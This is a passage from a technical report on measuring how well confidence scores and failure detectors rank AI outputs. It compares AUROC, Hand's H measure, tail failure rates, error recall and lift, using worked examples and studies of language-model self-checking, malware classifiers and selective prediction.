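Pandey and colleagues also tested the model on factual questions with its answers forced into a fixed structure. Stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and AUROC was 0.471 (95% confidence interval 0.456 to 0.485). Wrong answers therefore tended to get slightly higher confidence than right ones, although reversing the ranking would raise AUROC only to 0.529. Of all answers, 68% were both wrong and stated with at least 80% confidence.

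Scores in a narrow range can still rank outputs well. If every correct answer had a confidence of 99.2% and every wrong one 99.1%, AUROC would be 1. A small number of levels can also be enough, as with detector A, which has only five. The ranking suffers when most outputs share one level, or when the small differences that remain are unrelated to correctness. The averages that Pandey and colleagues report don't show how much each of these two problems contributed.

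Sampling five answers to each question and measuring their agreement gave much better rankings from the same model. The agreement score can take only a few values, but right and wrong answers receive them in different proportions, and AUROC reached 0.749 on the trivia questions and 0.789 on the mathematics problems. This method takes several times as much computation, which matters on a phone. Response length, which takes no extra computation, reached 0.680 on the mathematics problems but only 0.513 on trivia.

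Users could not make up for the uninformative confidence by reading the answers closely, according to another of their tests. They trained a classifier to separate right from wrong among 3,019 answers with high stated confidence, using 15 visible features such as length, readability and hedging words. Its AUROC was 0.548. They call this equivalent to chance, which is true only in the sense that it falls below 0.60, the minimum they chose as useful. The confidence interval, from 0.525 to 0.571, excludes 0.5, so the visible features do carry a faint signal, but it is too weak to protect users.

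### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on the base failure rate. Each axis of the ROC curve is a share within one class, so adding more correct outputs with the same spread of scores doesn't change the curve. If we replace each of detector A's 70 correct outputs with ten copies that have the same score, the base failure rate drops from 30% to about 4%, but AUROC is still 0.776. The share of failures in the least confident group, however, falls from 13 of 20 (65%) to 13 of 83 (16%). A review team therefore can't use AUROC alone to estimate how much of its time will go to outputs that were correct.

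AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. A correct output scored 0.90 counts the same against a failure scored 0.89 as against one scored 0.10. Scores can therefore improve by another measure without ranking outputs better. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Song and colleagues report that one version of their method had a Brier score (where lower is better) 0.182 below that of a simple moving average of the scores, but an AUROC 0.107 below that of the best simpler method.

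Finally, AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a system in use has only one. If one detector's ROC curve lies strictly above another's, AUROC ranks the two correctly, because the detector with the higher curve is better at every threshold, as *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) explains. But curves often cross. Hand argues that crossing is especially likely between similar classifiers, which are the ones researchers usually compare, and cites a comparison on ten datasets in which a single classifier dominated on only one dataset. When curves cross, the detector with the higher AUROC may be worse at the threshold that a hospital or company will use.

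The two high/low displays built from detector A show how this can happen. The AUROC is 0.714 with the cut after 60 outputs and 0.667 with the cut after 80. If the system accepts only the outputs marked "high", cutting after 60 lets through 9 failures and withholds 19 correct outputs, for 28 mistakes. Cutting after 80 lets through 17 failures and withholds 7 correct outputs, for 24 mistakes. Someone who thinks the two kinds of mistake are equally bad should prefer the display with the lower AUROC.

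### Hand's objection

Hand accepts that crossing curves are a known weakness of AUROC, but he thinks it has a deeper one. He argues that AUROC measures different classifiers by different standards, because it implicitly weights mistakes differently for each one.

His argument starts with a user who accepts or withholds outputs. Let c be the cost of accepting a failure, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of withholding a correct output. For any threshold, the user's loss per output is

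loss = c × (accepted failures ÷ all outputs) + (1 − c) × (withheld correct outputs ÷ all outputs)

For each value of c, some threshold makes this loss as small as possible. It accepts the outputs whose chance of being correct is above c, the same cut-off as H ÷ (B + H) in the rule from Subramani and colleagues. An evaluator who doesn't know c can choose weights for its possible values and average the smallest losses. Hand proves that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind. With r for the base failure rate,

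average smallest loss = 2 × r × (1 − r) × (1 − AUROC)

provided that the weight on each threshold matches the share of outputs that score there. (The formula is exact when the curve has no dents, which is true of detector A.) The weights on thresholds correspond to weights on c, and that correspondence differs from one classifier to another.

Detector A's five groups each hold 20% of the outputs, and the shares of correct outputs in them are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.35, so AUROC puts a weight of 20% on each of those values of c. The smallest losses at those values are 0.035, 0.085, 0.115, 0.130 and 0.105, and their average is 0.094, as the formula predicts. For the display that marks the top 60 outputs "high", AUROC instead puts 60% of the weight on c = 0.85 and 40% on c = 0.475, because 85% of those 60 outputs are correct, against 47.5% of the rest.

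For detector A, a fifth of the weight goes to users who think accepting a failure is 19 times as bad as withholding a correct output (c = 0.95). Rounding the same score reduces their weight to zero, even though it doesn't change how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. Hand likens comparing AUROCs to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, and then comparing the numbers.

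He proposes fixing the weights on c in advance. His default is a symmetric curve that gives most weight to equal costs and little to extreme ones. He rescales the result so that 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, and calls it the H measure. In an example with bank customers, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and another had an AUROC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. Both classifiers are poor and the differences are small, so the example shows that such reversals can occur but not that they often matter.

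### The reply, and what survives

Flach and colleagues separate two uses of AUROC. The first is as the chance that a random positive ranks ahead of a random negative. Used this way, it measures the same thing for every model, and they say Hand's criticism doesn't apply. The dispute is about the second use, as a summary of how well a classifier will do once someone sets a threshold.

Even for that use, Flach and colleagues reject Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead use the score of a randomly chosen output as the threshold and draw c independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The expected loss then falls linearly as AUROC rises. Neither the way they choose the threshold nor the way they draw c assumes costs that vary between classifiers, so the inconsistency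 disappears.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it assumes an odd user who sets the threshold without regard to the cost of mistakes. By their own calculation, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 under this scheme when both classes are given equal importance, because most of the random thresholds are bad. Their objection that the H measure's default weights are arbitrary is stronger. Hand concedes it, but answers that an arbitrary standard applied to everyone is better than one that changes with the classifier.

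The random threshold makes more sense for a team with a limited review budget. Setting the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen output makes every size of review queue equally likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) again call AUROC incoherent for classifiers that apply a fixed probability threshold, this time without appealing to costs, but they exempt screening, where staff can investigate only a certain proportion of cases. The threshold then depends on capacity and can reasonably fall at different probabilities for different classifiers.

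AUROC is a sound measure of how well a failure detector ranks outputs. It is also a consistent way to compare detectors that feed a review queue, where it is a rescaled average of error recall (the share of all failures that reviewers would find) over every possible review budget. It is a poor basis for choosing between detectors when the user will accept outputs above a fixed chance of being correct, as with the automated trader who needs 90%. That user should compare the detectors' losses at the relevant costs.

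Hand and Anagnostopoulos also warn that giving every review budget equal weight is seldom if ever appropriate, because a team that can check between 5% and 20% of outputs gains nothing from a good ranking at 80%. If the team already knows its budget, they recommend counting the mistakes at that budget instead of using AUROC.

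## Failure rates among the most and least confident 20%

The top-20% risk is the failure rate among the 20% of outputs with the highest confidence scores, and the bottom-20% risk is the failure rate among the 20% with the lowest. Detector A has 1 failure among its 20 most confident outputs and 13 among its 20 least confident, so its top-20% risk is 5% and its bottom-20% risk is 65%, compared with a base failure rate of 30%.

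Like AUROC, both figures depend only on the order of the scores.

### Ties at the cut

Detector A's groups happen to end exactly where the cuts fall. The display that shows "high" for its 60 most confident outputs and "low" for the other 40 is harder to evaluate, because there is no way to tell which 20 of the 40 "low" outputs are the least confident. Those 40 include 21 failures, so a set of 20 could contain anywhere from 1 to 20 failures. Software that picks the 20 by row order could report a bottom-20% risk anywhere from 5% to 100%.

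Gulati and Wunder resolve such ties by using the expected result of a random choice. Suppose j places remain after the evaluator has taken every output with a lower score (or higher, for the top 20%), and the tied group has g outputs, of which w are failures. The evaluator then counts j × w ÷ g failures from that group. For the "low" outputs this gives 20 × 21 ÷ 40 = 10.5 failures, or a bottom-20% risk of 52.5%. For the "high" outputs it gives 20 × 9 ÷ 60 = 3 failures, or a top-20% risk of 15%. The evaluator doesn't draw at random, so repeating the calculation gives the same answer.

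Ties at the cut are often a minor problem for continuous scores. Gulati and Wunder tested one such score, the probability a language model gives to "yes" when it judges whether its own answer is right. Between 68% and 96% of these probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problems. Many were exactly equal, and one model's 1,319 answers had only 144 different values. Even so, no more than two answers were ever tied at a 5% cut. The tie rule matters much more for agreement among five samples, which can take only a few values.

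### Papers that reverse "top" and "bottom"

Many papers use scores that rise with the risk of failure, so the least trusted cases are at the top of their rankings. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares five scores for an image classifier, all of which are higher when the classifier is more likely to be wrong, and accepts images from the lowest score upwards. A "top-20%" failure rate from such a ranking would correspond to the bottom-20% risk in this report.

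*PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy et al., 2024) tests detectors on models that predict quantities, and uses "top 20th percentile" to mean the test cases with the largest actual errors, regardless of the detector's scores. A detector gets a false negative when it puts one of these cases in a low-risk group. This definition removes the need to choose an error tolerance for each task, but it counts 20% of cases as high-risk even if the model is accurate on all of them.

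### What the two ends are good for

The top-20% risk is the failure rate among the most confident 20% of outputs. If a hospital released the most confident 20% of detector A's outputs without checking them, and new cases resembled the old ones, about one in twenty of them would be wrong.

The bottom-20% risk shows how many outputs reviewers must check to find each failure. Reviewers who check detector A's 20 least confident outputs find 13 failures, or one for every 1.5 checks. Reviewers who picked outputs at random would need about 3.3 checks for each failure. A high bottom-20% risk is therefore a good result for the detector, even though it is a failure rate.

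Finding a failure doesn't always lead to fixing it. Gulati and Wunder tested a cheap alternative to human review, in which the model answers a question five more times and the majority answer replaces the original. When they did this for all 1,308 school mathematics problems given to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it corrected 120 of about 229 wrong answers and made 28 right answers wrong. Even if a detector had found every wrong answer, this method would have left almost half of them wrong. Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, measures errors among the cases a system keeps and cautions that this doesn't simulate what a clinician would decide about the rest.

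### Error recall and the risk that remains

A review team usually also wants to know what share of all failures it will find and how many will remain among the outputs it doesn't review. Both follow from the failure rate among the least confident 20%.

Let N be the number of outputs and p the base failure rate, so there are pN failures. The review budget b is the fraction of outputs that the team can check, starting with the least confident. Error recall R is the share of all failures that fall within that budget. The team checks bN outputs and finds RpN failures, which leaves (1 − R)pN failures among the (1 − b)N outputs it didn't check. Dividing gives

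- risk among reviewed outputs = pR ÷ b
- risk among unreviewed outputs = p(1 − R) ÷ (1 − b)

With a budget of 20%, the risk among reviewed outputs is the bottom-20% risk. For detector A, p is 0.3 and R is 13/30, so the bottom-20% risk is 0.3 × (13/30) ÷ 0.2 = 65%, as before. Of the 80 unreviewed outputs, 17 are failures, so the remaining risk is 21.25%.

The remaining risk covers only the unreviewed outputs. If reviewers corrected all 13 failures they found, 17 failures would remain among all 100 outputs, an overall rate of 17%. If they instead reviewed a random 20%, R would on average equal b, which is 30%. The drop from 30% to 21.25% is therefore due to the ranking.

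Gulati and Wunder prove the formula for the remaining risk and warn against treating recall and remaining risk as separate pieces of evidence. Once p and b are fixed, each determines the other. If one detector has higher recall than another at a given budget, it must also have lower remaining risk on the same outputs.

Their results also show why gains in recall are hard to compare between models. Using a budget of 5%, they compared each model's own "yes" probability with a probe of its activations. On school mathematics problems, the probe raised error recall by 22.5 percentage points for a Gemma model and 10.7 points for the Llama model. But the error rate among unreviewed answers fell more for Llama (2.0 points) than for Gemma (1.4 points), because Llama was wrong on 18% of the problems and Gemma on only 6%.

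### What the base rate allows

Error recall can't exceed 1, so the bottom-20% risk can't exceed p ÷ 0.2, or five times the base failure rate. Suppose 5 outputs in 100 are failures. A perfect detector ranks all 5 at the bottom, but the other 15 outputs in the bottom 20 are still correct, so its bottom-20% risk is 25%, far below detector A's 65%.

| Base failure rate | Highest possible bottom-20% risk | Highest possible ratio to the base rate |
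|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6% | 8% | 5 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 |
| 30% | 100% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

The lowest rate in the table comes from real hardware. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, count 31,881 failures in 2.0 million drive-years, or about 1.6% a year. If an operator whose drives fail at that rate replaced the riskiest fifth of them each year, at least 92% of the replaced drives would have survived the year, even with a perfect ranking.

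A low base rate also makes the most confident 20% look good. A top-20% risk of 5% is impressive for detector A, which has a base rate of 30%. If only 5% of all outputs were failures, a random ordering would average the same risk.

Evaluators should therefore report each rate along with its ratio to the base rate, often called the lift. A group with a lift of 1 fails as often as outputs in general. Detector A's lift is 65 ÷ 30 = 2.2 for the least confident 20% and 5 ÷ 30 = 0.17 for the most confident 20%. Dividing the formula for the reviewed outputs by p shows that the lift for the least confident group is R ÷ b, the share of failures found divided by the share of outputs checked.

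*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a language model that turns clinical questions into database queries, 95 of which were wrong out of 2,180 (4.4%). Two uncertainty measures, each split at its median, divided the queries into four groups of roughly equal size. In the group where both measures were high, only 8.9% of the queries were wrong, so reviewers would check about 11 queries for each error they found. Yet this group contained 48 of the 95 errors, so reviewing about a quarter of the queries would catch half of the errors. The error rate among the remaining queries was 2.9%. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong clinical query can do.

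The lift can't exceed 1 ÷ b. It also can't exceed 1 ÷ p, because no group can have a failure rate above 100%. Detector A's lift of 2.2 is about the same as the clinical group's 2.0, but detector A is closer to its limit of 3.3 than the clinical group is to its limit of about 4. *Regression Enrichment Surfaces* (2020), a paper on drug screening, corrects for this by dividing the number of hits by the largest number that the cut-offs allow. Doing the same for failures gives 13 out of a possible 20 (65%) for detector A and 48 out of a possible 95 (51%) for the clinical queries.

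The ceiling can also make a nearly perfect result look poor. On competition mathematics, Gulati and Wunder's probe found 10.1% of the Llama model's errors with a 5% budget. The model was wrong on 49.4% of the problems, so even a perfect detector would have found only 0.05 ÷ 0.494, or 10.1%. Almost every answer the probe selected was wrong. For Gemma on the school problems, recall at the same budget was higher, at 48.7%, but much further below the 82% that a perfect detector would have reached.

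### The same measurements in other fields

Researchers in several fields report one or both of these rates under different names. In selective classification, the top-20% risk is the selective risk at 20% coverage, and the risk that remains after a 20% review is the selective risk at 80% coverage. Gogulapati reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and *Beyond Benchmark Scores* reports it at 80% and 90%. These coverages suit a system that answers most cases and abstains on a few. Measuring how often the most confident outputs are wrong requires a much lower coverage.

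A lift table divides the ranking into equal-sized groups, usually tenths, and gives each group's failure rate and its lift, which is that rate divided by the base rate. Detector A's five groups have lifts of 0.17, 0.5, 0.83, 1.33 and 2.17. Yang and Wang plot a chart of this kind for their factory-inspection scores, where a higher score means higher risk. Failure rates generally increased with the score, though the curves differed considerably between training runs. A full table takes more space than two tail rates, but it includes the middle of the ranking, where detector A has 16 of its 30 failures.

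The closest equivalent to lift is the enrichment factor, used in drug screening. Chemists use a model to rank a large library of compounds, then test the highest-ranked ones in the laboratory to find as many active compounds as possible. The enrichment factor is the share of active compounds among those selected, divided by the share in the whole library, so random selection gives a value of 1. *WelQrate* (2024), a benchmark for such models, computes it for the 100 highest-ranked compounds. Enrichment factors can be far larger than any lift at a 20% cut. In *DOCKSTRING* (2021), which ranks about a billion compounds, the highest possible value is 1,000.

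*An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening Models* (2024) suggests estimating enrichment without labelling a whole library, by comparing the share of known active compounds that score above the cut with the share of random compounds that do. For a failure detector, the ratio of the two shares is again R ÷ b. A team with a set of known failures could compare the share of them that fall below a given score with the share of ordinary outputs that do, without checking whether each ordinary output was correct. The estimate would be good only if the known failures were typical, and failures that users noticed and reported may well be easier to detect than the rest.

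### Why 20%

The 20% cutoff is a convention. A smaller group shows more clearly how the detector behaves where its score is highest or lowest, but its failure rate is estimated from fewer outputs. With a 40% cutoff, detector A's failure rates are 10% for the most confident group and 52.5% for the least confident, both closer to the base rate than with a 20% cutoff. But the most confident 20% contains only one failure. One more would double the group's failure rate, and a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

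Psychologists face a similar trade-off when they compare only the people at the two extremes of a scale. If the measurements are normally distributed, the comparison is most likely to detect a weak relationship when each group contains about 27% of the people, and a strong one when each contains about 23%. *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed* found by simulation that the best share was about the same for other distributions, except a uniform one. These results are about detecting a relationship and don't establish the best group size for estimating a failure rate, but they suggest that a cut near a fifth or a quarter is reasonable for a first look.

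Software engineers also use 20% when they test models that predict which code contains bugs. One measure is the percentage of defects a developer can find by inspecting the top 20% of lines of code. *On the Use of Deep Learning in Software Defect Prediction* (2022), a survey, traces this measure to a 2013 paper. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) still uses 20% of the lines as its limit on inspection effort, citing earlier work. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) calls recall at 20% effort the most practical measure of its kind. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) uses the same cut but concedes there is "nothing magical about the number 20%".

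The engineers' 20% is a share of the work, so a long file counts for more than a short one, whereas a failure detector's 20% is normally a share of outputs. The two are the same only if all outputs take about the same time to check, which Gulati and Wunder assume. If a detector tends to give long reports low scores, a team with time for 20% of the work won't finish reading the least confident 20% of the reports.

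The choice of cutoff can also change which detector looks better. With a 5% budget, Gulati and Wunder's probe found more errors than the model's own judgment in all six comparisons. With a 20% budget, there was no clear difference for two of the three models on the school problems. For the clinical queries, the uncertainty measures identified a quarter with twice the usual error rate, but their AUROC within that quarter was about 0.52, so a team that could check only 5% of the queries would do little better than to pick them at random from that quarter. Narrowing the most confident group can also make it less accurate. On one signal in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a test of a detector for alignment failures, the most confident 10% of decisions were less accurate than the most confident 20%.

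A team that knows what share of outputs it can check, or what share it wants to release unchecked, should use those shares instead of 20%. If evaluators have no particular use in mind, 20% is a familiar choice. They should set the cutoff before they see the failure labels, because otherwise they could pick the one that makes their detector look best.

### Malware classifiers with 400 reviews a month

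*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) measures error recall with a fixed number of reviews. It uses ten classifiers that label Android apps as malicious or harmless, and four configurations of a method that adds its own confidence score to an existing classifier. Some classifiers have two scores, so there are sixteen ways to rank the predictions.

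The main dataset simulates a security team's work over several years. Each classifier trained on about 68,000 apps from 2021 and then labelled new apps month by month. At the end of each month, it was updated with the correct labels for 400 of that month's apps, which it had selected for their uncertainty. For each ranking, Herzog and colleagues calculated the share of each month's errors that fell among the 400 most uncertain apps, then averaged this share over 30 months and five repetitions.

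The averages ranged from 17.2% to 30.6%. Choosing 400 apps at random would have found 11.7% of the errors, because 400 apps were on average 11.7% of a month's arrivals. Every ranking was therefore better than chance, but none placed more than a third of the errors among the 400 apps analysts would review. The classifiers were typically wrong on about 8% of apps, so a perfect ranking could have placed all of an average month's errors among those 400, and the base rate doesn't explain the low recall. If the classifier with the best recall had that typical error rate, review would have lowered the error rate among the remaining apps only from about 8.1% to 6.4%.

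With budgets of 50, 100 and 200 apps, the best recalls were 7.2%, 12.0% and 19.2%. Recall rose with the budget, but lift fell from about 4.9 at 50 apps to 2.6 at 400, so errors were most concentrated among the very least confident predictions. The comparison is approximate because classifiers with smaller budgets also had fewer labels to learn from.

Some rankings had high error rates among their most confident predictions. CADE measures how far an app lies from the nearest class centre and ranks predictions for closer apps as more confident. Of its most confident 1% of predictions, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the average rate. The error rate stayed above average until the selection grew to about the most confident 35%, so the top 20% contained more errors than a random selection would. Another classifier, DRMD, was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% but on only 5.5% of its most confident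 10%, so even a 10% cut would have hidden the problem. DRMD also had the highest error recall of all sixteen rankings at 400 apps, which shows that a ranking can perform well among its least confident predictions and still perform badly among its most confident ones.

These figures come from one dataset, on which every classifier got worse at detecting malware over the 30 months. Rankings may do better on a more stable task.

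Herzog and colleagues also tested withholding the system's uncertain predictions. They scored the accepted predictions by F1, which falls with missed malware and false alarms but doesn't count harmless apps that were correctly cleared. For nine of the sixteen rankings, withholding predictions lowered F1 because it removed correct detections of malware faster than it removed errors. In one case, where two scores ranked the same classifier's predictions, the score with the better error recall (27.4% against 17.2%) had the worse F1 on accepted apps (25.8% against 43.2%), although the two scores also withheld different numbers of apps. Error recall doesn't measure this loss because it doesn't depend on which correct predictions go to review along with the errors.

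## When AUROC and the tail failure rates disagree

A detector can rank well among the least confident outputs and badly among the most confident, as DRMD did on Android apps. AUROC can't show this, because it reduces the whole ranking to one number. The two tail failure rates show it, but they leave out the middle of the ranking. Two more invented detectors, B and C, illustrate both problems. They score the same 100 outputs as detector A, and again give all 20 outputs in each group the same score.

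| Failures in each group | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–20 (most confident) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 21–40 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 41–60 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 61–80 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 81–100 (least confident) | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.681 |
| Top-20% risk | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Bottom-20% risk | 65% | 85% | 65% |

### Equal AUROC, different ends

Detectors A and B have the same AUROC because both score 1,630 of the 2,100 possible points when failures are paired with correct outputs. B is better for finding failures. A team that checks the 20 least confident outputs finds 17 failures with B and 13 with A. But B is worse for deciding which outputs to trust. If a hospital releases the 20 most confident outputs unchecked, three of them are failures with B and one with A.

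Which detector is better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a failure is as bad as withholding a correct output, the best policy with either detector is to accept 80 outputs. Detector B then makes 16 mistakes (13 accepted failures and 3 withheld correct outputs), and A makes 24. Vuk and Curk (2006) note in *ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot* that two ROC curves can have the same area but considerably different accuracy. A is better for a user who needs outputs with at least a 90% chance of being correct. Its most confident group is 95% correct, while no group in B is more than 85% correct, so this user could accept nothing from B.

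### Equal ends, different AUROC

Detector C has the same tail failure rates as A but a much lower AUROC. The difference comes entirely from the middle 60 outputs, which C ranks partly backwards. Of the outputs ranked 21–40, 40% are failures, compared with 15% of those ranked 61–80.

The tail rates put only loose limits on AUROC. With 1 failure in the top group and 13 in the bottom group, the other 16 failures are in the middle with 44 correct outputs. If all 16 ranked below all 44 correct outputs, AUROC would be 0.896. If they all ranked above, it would be 0.561. A random order in the middle would give 0.729 on average, so C ranks the middle outputs worse than chance.

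Whether this matters depends on what happens to the middle outputs. If a hospital releases the top 20, sends the bottom 20 to a radiologist and treats the other 60 alike, A and C are equally useful. If it later decides to release the top 40, it will release 4 errors with A and 9 with C, a difference it could not have predicted from the tail rates.

### AUROC as an average over review budgets

Gulati and Wunder explain these disagreements with an identity that links AUROC to error recall. With p for the base failure rate,

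average error recall over all review budgets = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC

The average weights every budget from 0% to 100% equally. To see why the identity holds, suppose a team picks one output at random and reviews everything that scores lower. Every review size is then equally likely, apart from a small correction for dataset size. With probability p the chosen output is a failure, and on average half of the failures score below it. With probability 1 − p the chosen output is correct, and the average share of failures that score below it is the AUROC. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the formula. Ties count as one half.

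For detector A, the formula gives 0.3/2 + 0.7 × 0.776 = 0.693. Counting the failures found at each budget gives the same number.

| Review budget | Found with A | Found with B | Found with C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| 40% | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| 60% | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| 80% | 29 | 27 | 29 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average error recall | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.627 |

Because all outputs in a group have the same score, recall rises in a straight line between these budgets. A's average recall is therefore 0.2 × (13 + 21 + 26 + 29 + 15) ÷ 30, or 0.693, where the 15 is half of the final 30. Detector B finds four more failures than A at a 20% budget, the same number at 40%, and two fewer at both 60% and 80%. These differences add up to zero, so the AUROCs are equal.

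The tail rates come from two points on this curve. The bottom-20% risk depends on the failures found at a 20% budget, and the top-20% risk on those not yet found at 80%. AUROC depends on the area under the whole curve. Curves A and B have the same area but pass through different points, while A and C pass through the same two points but have different areas.

Average recall has a narrower range than AUROC. With a base failure rate p of 30%, it is 0.5 for a random ranking and 0.85 for a perfect one, because even a perfect detector needs 30 checks to find all 30 failures in 100 cases. When failures are rare, p/2 is close to zero and average recall is nearly the same as AUROC.

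The identity is at least twenty years old. Vuk and Curk derived an equivalent formula for the lift chart, which marketers use to plot how many buyers they would reach by mailing a given share of households. The area under that chart, divided by the total number of buyers, is average recall. Gulati and Wunder apply it to failure detection and, like Hand and Anagnostopoulos, object to giving every review budget equal weight.

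### Language models checking their own mathematics

Gulati and Wunder tested whether this matters in practice. They used three open models: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model attempted problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then read each of its solutions and judged whether it was correct.

They compared two scores from this judging step. The judge's score is the probability the model gives to "yes", divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no". The probe uses the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier parts of the text. They used labelled training answers to pick the 32 heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and to train five small neural networks on those heads' activations. The probe's score is the average of the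 networks' outputs. They fixed this design in advance for all six combinations of model and problem set, then tested both scores on separate answers.

The judge's probability is a fair baseline. Using only the model's yes-or-no verdict would have created many ties and reduced the judge's AUROC by 0.15 to 0.29, making the probe look far better by comparison.

| Model and problems | Base failure rate | AUROC, judge | AUROC, probe | Error recall at 5%, judge | Error recall at 5%, probe | Highest possible recall |
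|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma, MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen, MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama, MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% | 10% |

With a 5% review budget, the probe increased error recall by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points (median 7.4), and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. With a 10% budget, the probe was again ahead in all six settings, but only four intervals excluded zero.

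The clearest disagreement is for Qwen on GSM8K. The probe's AUROC was 0.015 lower than the judge's (confidence interval −0.048 to +0.017), so there is no reason to prefer the probe on AUROC. But the model made about 107 errors in 1,319 answers. A reviewer who checked 66 answers would find 43 of those errors with the probe and 33 with the judge, a gain in recall of 9.3 percentage points. By the identity, average recall over all budgets was 0.829 for the probe and 0.843 for the judge, so the judge must have found more errors at some larger budgets, just as detector A overtakes B.

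The size of the AUROC gain also poorly predicted the gain in recall at 5%. For Llama on MATH, the probe had its largest AUROC advantage (0.169) but found only 2.1 percentage points more errors, because the judge was already close to the highest possible recall. For Gemma on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC advantage was only 0.030, but its gain in recall was the largest.

Gulati and Wunder also report average precision, which summarizes the whole ranking but can be more sensitive than AUROC to its low end. To compute it, an evaluator goes up the ranking from the least confident output, notes at each failure what share of the outputs so far are failures, and averages those shares. For Qwen on GSM8K, average precision was 0.538 for the probe and 0.419 for the judge, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. It showed the probe's advantage where AUROC did not, but it still doesn't give the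 number of errors found at a particular budget.

The study is good evidence that AUROC and recall at a small budget can favour different scores, but weaker evidence that activations contain information missing from the model's output. The probe learned from roughly 7,000 labelled answers in each setting, while the judge's score used none, and Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a classifier trained on output features would be a fairer comparison. They checked whether the probe was mostly relying on features such as the length of a solution. Removing whatever a linear model could predict from seven such features lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.012 to 0.035. The results apply only to the kind of problem each probe trained on, since every probe lost accuracy when they moved it to the other dataset.

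*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing an uncertainty score with a modified version, for language models that call software functions. Its measures include the prediction rejection ratio, the reduction in risk from rejecting a fixed share of outputs divided by the reduction that a perfect ranking would achieve. Rejecting 20 of the 100 invented outputs lowers the failure rate from 30% to 21.25% with detector A, 16.25% with B, and 12.5% with a perfect ranking, so the ratio is 0.50 for A and 0.79 for B. In the function-calling study, the modified score had a better ratio on all ten splits of the data at both rejection rates tested, while the AUROC differences were small and went in both directions.

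### Entropy scores at strict error targets

The examples so far mostly concern the least confident outputs. A system that answers only when it is confident depends on the most confident ones, and entropy scores can fail there. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). For each model, 700 questions from each set were used for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing.

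Semantic entropy was the strongest of their three entropy scores. They computed it from ten sampled answers to each question and compared it with a correctness probe trained on the model's activations, and with the score from a small classifier that takes both as inputs.

If all ten samples mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. For a Qwen model on trivia, many answers had an entropy at or near zero, and some of them were false. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so a system must accept all of them or none. Tightening the threshold therefore can't bring the failure rate below that of the tied group, unless answers with higher entropy fail less often. The high/low display built from detector A has the same problem. It marks 60 outputs "high", and 9 of them are failures, so a user can't use it to get an error rate below 15%. With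 the original five-level score, the user could select 20 outputs with an error rate of 5%.

Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave wrong answers to about half of the BioASQ questions. Phillips and colleagues report that with the entropy scores alone, its error rate did not fall to 15% unless it answered almost no questions. When they tuned the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above it. Adding the correctness probe brought the error rate closer to the target.

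Semantic entropy nevertheless had the higher AUROC in this case, at 0.811 against 0.791 for the combined score. The combined score did better on two measures that depend on which answers the system accepts. The first is the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the failure rate among accepted answers, averaged over all coverages, minus the result for a perfect ranking. It was 0.114 for the combined score and 0.132 for semantic entropy. The second is target calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between a target error rate and the error rate on the test questions, for targets between 5% and 30% and with each threshold tuned on a separate set of questions. It was 0.061 for the combined score and 0.071 for semantic entropy.

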